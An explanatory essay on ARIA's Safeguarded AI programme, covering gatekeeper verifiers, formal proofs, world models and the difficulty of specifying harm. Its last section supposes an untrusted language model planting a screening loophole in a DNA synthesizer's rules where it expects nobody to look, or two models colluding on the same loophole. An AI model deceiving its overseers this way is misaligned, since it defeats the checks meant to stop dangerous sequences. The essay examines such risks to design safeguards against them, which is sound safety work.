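Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with a plan to fund tools, specialised machine learning and applications. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that blocks any output without a valid guarantee.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant. He expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, the £18 million for this work went into tools for modelling, proof and review. ARIA therefore decided that AI progress would supply some of the expertise it had planned to pay for, but the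 tools it funded still depend on people to write and audit specifications.

ARIA has also dropped a planned call for applications that combine software with physical processes, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of the threat, not the difficulty of world models, though world models are much easier to build for cybersecurity than for physical processes. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them, whose targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

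ARIA's budgets for these projects suggest that it expects computing to replace some labour. In its call for projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA expected teams of two to four people, grants of £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and up to £200,000 of computing in each eight-week cycle. Over the roughly eight cycles in a 15-month project, computing could cost up to £1.6 million, or roughly half the grant. The teams still need to cover security, formal methods, AI and the target system, and ARIA runs a matching service for applicants who lack one of these skills.

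### The verifier and the software around an AI system

Proof automation helps most with the verifier, because a sound checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work on a verified program into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving it correct. In 2023 they thought the last two steps were the hard ones. Models now do both for much ordinary software, which leaves the specification, the step Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to do.

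Much of the software around an AI system suits this kind of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain known pathogens. The specification for a synthesizer could be that it never makes a sequence containing anything on a fixed list. The world model would cover little more than the machine's processor and moving parts. Agents could probably prove the software correct for every possible order. The proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or two permitted pieces that a customer joins together later.

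Even these specifications take more work than proponents expected. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but Google DeepMind needed 26,000 trusted lines to connect Signal's security goals to machine instructions. ARIA notes that the behaviour of many processors is documented only in prose manuals, which are hundreds of pages long and sometimes ambiguous.

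Software is also only part of the cybersecurity problem. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that also use methods such as deceiving staff or compromising a supplier, which a proof about code doesn't rule out.

Proving things about the AI model itself is harder. A neural network is produced by training, so there is no programmer's design from which to take an invariant. Ammann thinks a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and suggests certificates instead. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, a function V that measures how far the grid is from stable operation. If V falls by at least 10% at every step from every state, less than 1% of any disturbance remains after 50 steps. An AI system can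 search for a suitable V, and a small checker then confirms the 10% claim. But the proof covers only the states in the model of the grid, which engineers still have to provide.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics argue that nobody can model the most serious risks in enough detail. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require a detailed model of the virus and the human body over months or years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified bacterial cell, while a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critique published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares meeting this demand to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It supports verifying software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

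Some supporters of formal guarantees accept much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda, but describes constructing sound abstractions of physical laws as challenging. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must also include human society, since AI affects people's relationships and institutions as much as it affects physical things.

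The best reply is that a safety proof doesn't always need an accurate prediction of what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything a person might do, and that the verifier prove the system safe in every case. For a household robot, it may be enough to assume that a person can walk in any direction at up to two metres a second. The verifier can then prove, without a theory of human behaviour, that the robot always stops in time.

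This works less well when the harm depends on people's choices. If a chatbot's reader might do anything with an answer, almost no answer would pass, because some of the possible actions are harmful. The DNA machine could be restricted to making only sequences already known to be harmless, but it would then refuse most new medicines. A cautious model avoids the need for a scientific breakthrough but makes the system less useful, and someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

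Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. I don't think this follows, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. They argue more convincingly that all safety methods rest on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, though they may still be false.

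### Drafting world models with AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that language models write world models as readable probabilistic programs, which experts in the field can audit. They expect accuracy to be the main difficulty, as it was for the leading language models that described running software in SysMoBench. The SysMoBench researchers could at least check each description against the real system. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that existing measures often assume a correct reference model, which doesn't exist for many real-world situations.

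*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic. It cites methods that learn a world model along with a measure of its error, and envisions agents that keep correcting the model as they act. The measured error could serve as the ε in the formula above, but only in situations similar to those where it was measured. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup if the world stops matching the model. This can protect a power grid if the monitor reacts before the damage occurs.

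Much of the remaining labour is not mathematical. One ARIA team, which studies how AI could manage the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of their processes. A language model could have helped write the models, but the team probably had to learn much of what it needed from those people.

### Deciding what counts as harm

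Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could replace this requirement with something measurable, such as a ban on certain topics. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable AI system may find outputs that satisfy the measure and still do harm. A valid proof that the system obeys the ban would not prevent that harm.

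AI can help people write better specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want it to check that a specification covers everything desirable, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the DNA machine, such a case might be a vaccine company's order for a weakened virus. A biosecurity expert could say, without reading any logic, whether the machine should accept the order. ARIA has paid for tools of this kind. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a £14.2 million funding call whose possible uses included AI assistants that help people write and review world models and safety specifications.

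The experts may still disagree with each other and with the people who bear the risk. Ammann treats combining their preferences fairly as an open problem. A model can explain the options, but no proof can determine whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable.

### When an untrusted model writes the specification

ARIA's call claims that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That is largely true of proofs, but not of specifications.

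Suppose a language model drafts the DNA machine's rules and exempts repeat orders from screening. If the rules define a repeat order as one with the same customer and order number, a customer could get a harmless order approved and then change the sequence. The proof would still be valid, but the machine would make the new sequence without screening it. The loophole could be a mistake, or the model could have put it there on purpose, where it expected nobody to look.

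If a second model wrote the rules independently, comparing the two versions would probably expose this loophole, because they would differ on the changed repeat order. But two untrustworthy models might deliberately leave the same loophole.

ARIA adds a separate team of attackers, who can see all of a project's work and spend a week of each eight-week cycle trying to break the resulting system, whatever its specification requires. This is a good way to test a firewall, but it is much less useful for checking a model of how diseases spread, since nobody can release a virus to find out whether the model was right.

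As another precaution for the verifier, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the proof-writing model only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a proof checker. Such a model would have little knowledge of the outside world and few ways to affect it. The same precaution can't protect the specification and world model, because drafting a definition of harm requires knowing a lot about people and how they get hurt. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The less people can trust the models, the more of the specification and world model they will have to write and audit themselves.
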